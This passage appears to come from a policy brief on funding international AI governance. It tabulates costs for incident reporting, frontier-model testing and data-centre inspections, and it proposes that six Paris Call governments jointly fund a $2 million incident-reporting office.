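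| Travel to the dialogue for one official from each of the 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives | $390,000 a year | With donors |
| Fees for panel members | $1.2 million a year | With donors or a small budget increase |
| A ten-person office to collect incident reports | $2 million a year | With donors or a small budget increase |
| Testing frontier models on the British scale | $80 million to $105 million a year | No |
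| Inspecting data centres worldwide | Probably over $100 million a year | No |
| The proposed global fund | $3 billion in all | No |

The estimate for inspections is the least certain, because nobody has designed the system. The IAEA spends well over $100 million a year on nuclear inspections, and AI inspectors would also need equipment that doesn't exist yet. If governments agreed to a treaty, they would have to pay for its inspectors separately.

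The incident office looks like the best use of a small amount of new money. The six governments that signed the Paris Call in November promised quick results on incident reporting, and splitting the office's cost of $2 million a year would come to about $330,000 each. They could start it themselves and offer it to the UN later, without waiting for the Assembly to find the money or the Security Council to choose a Secretary-General.
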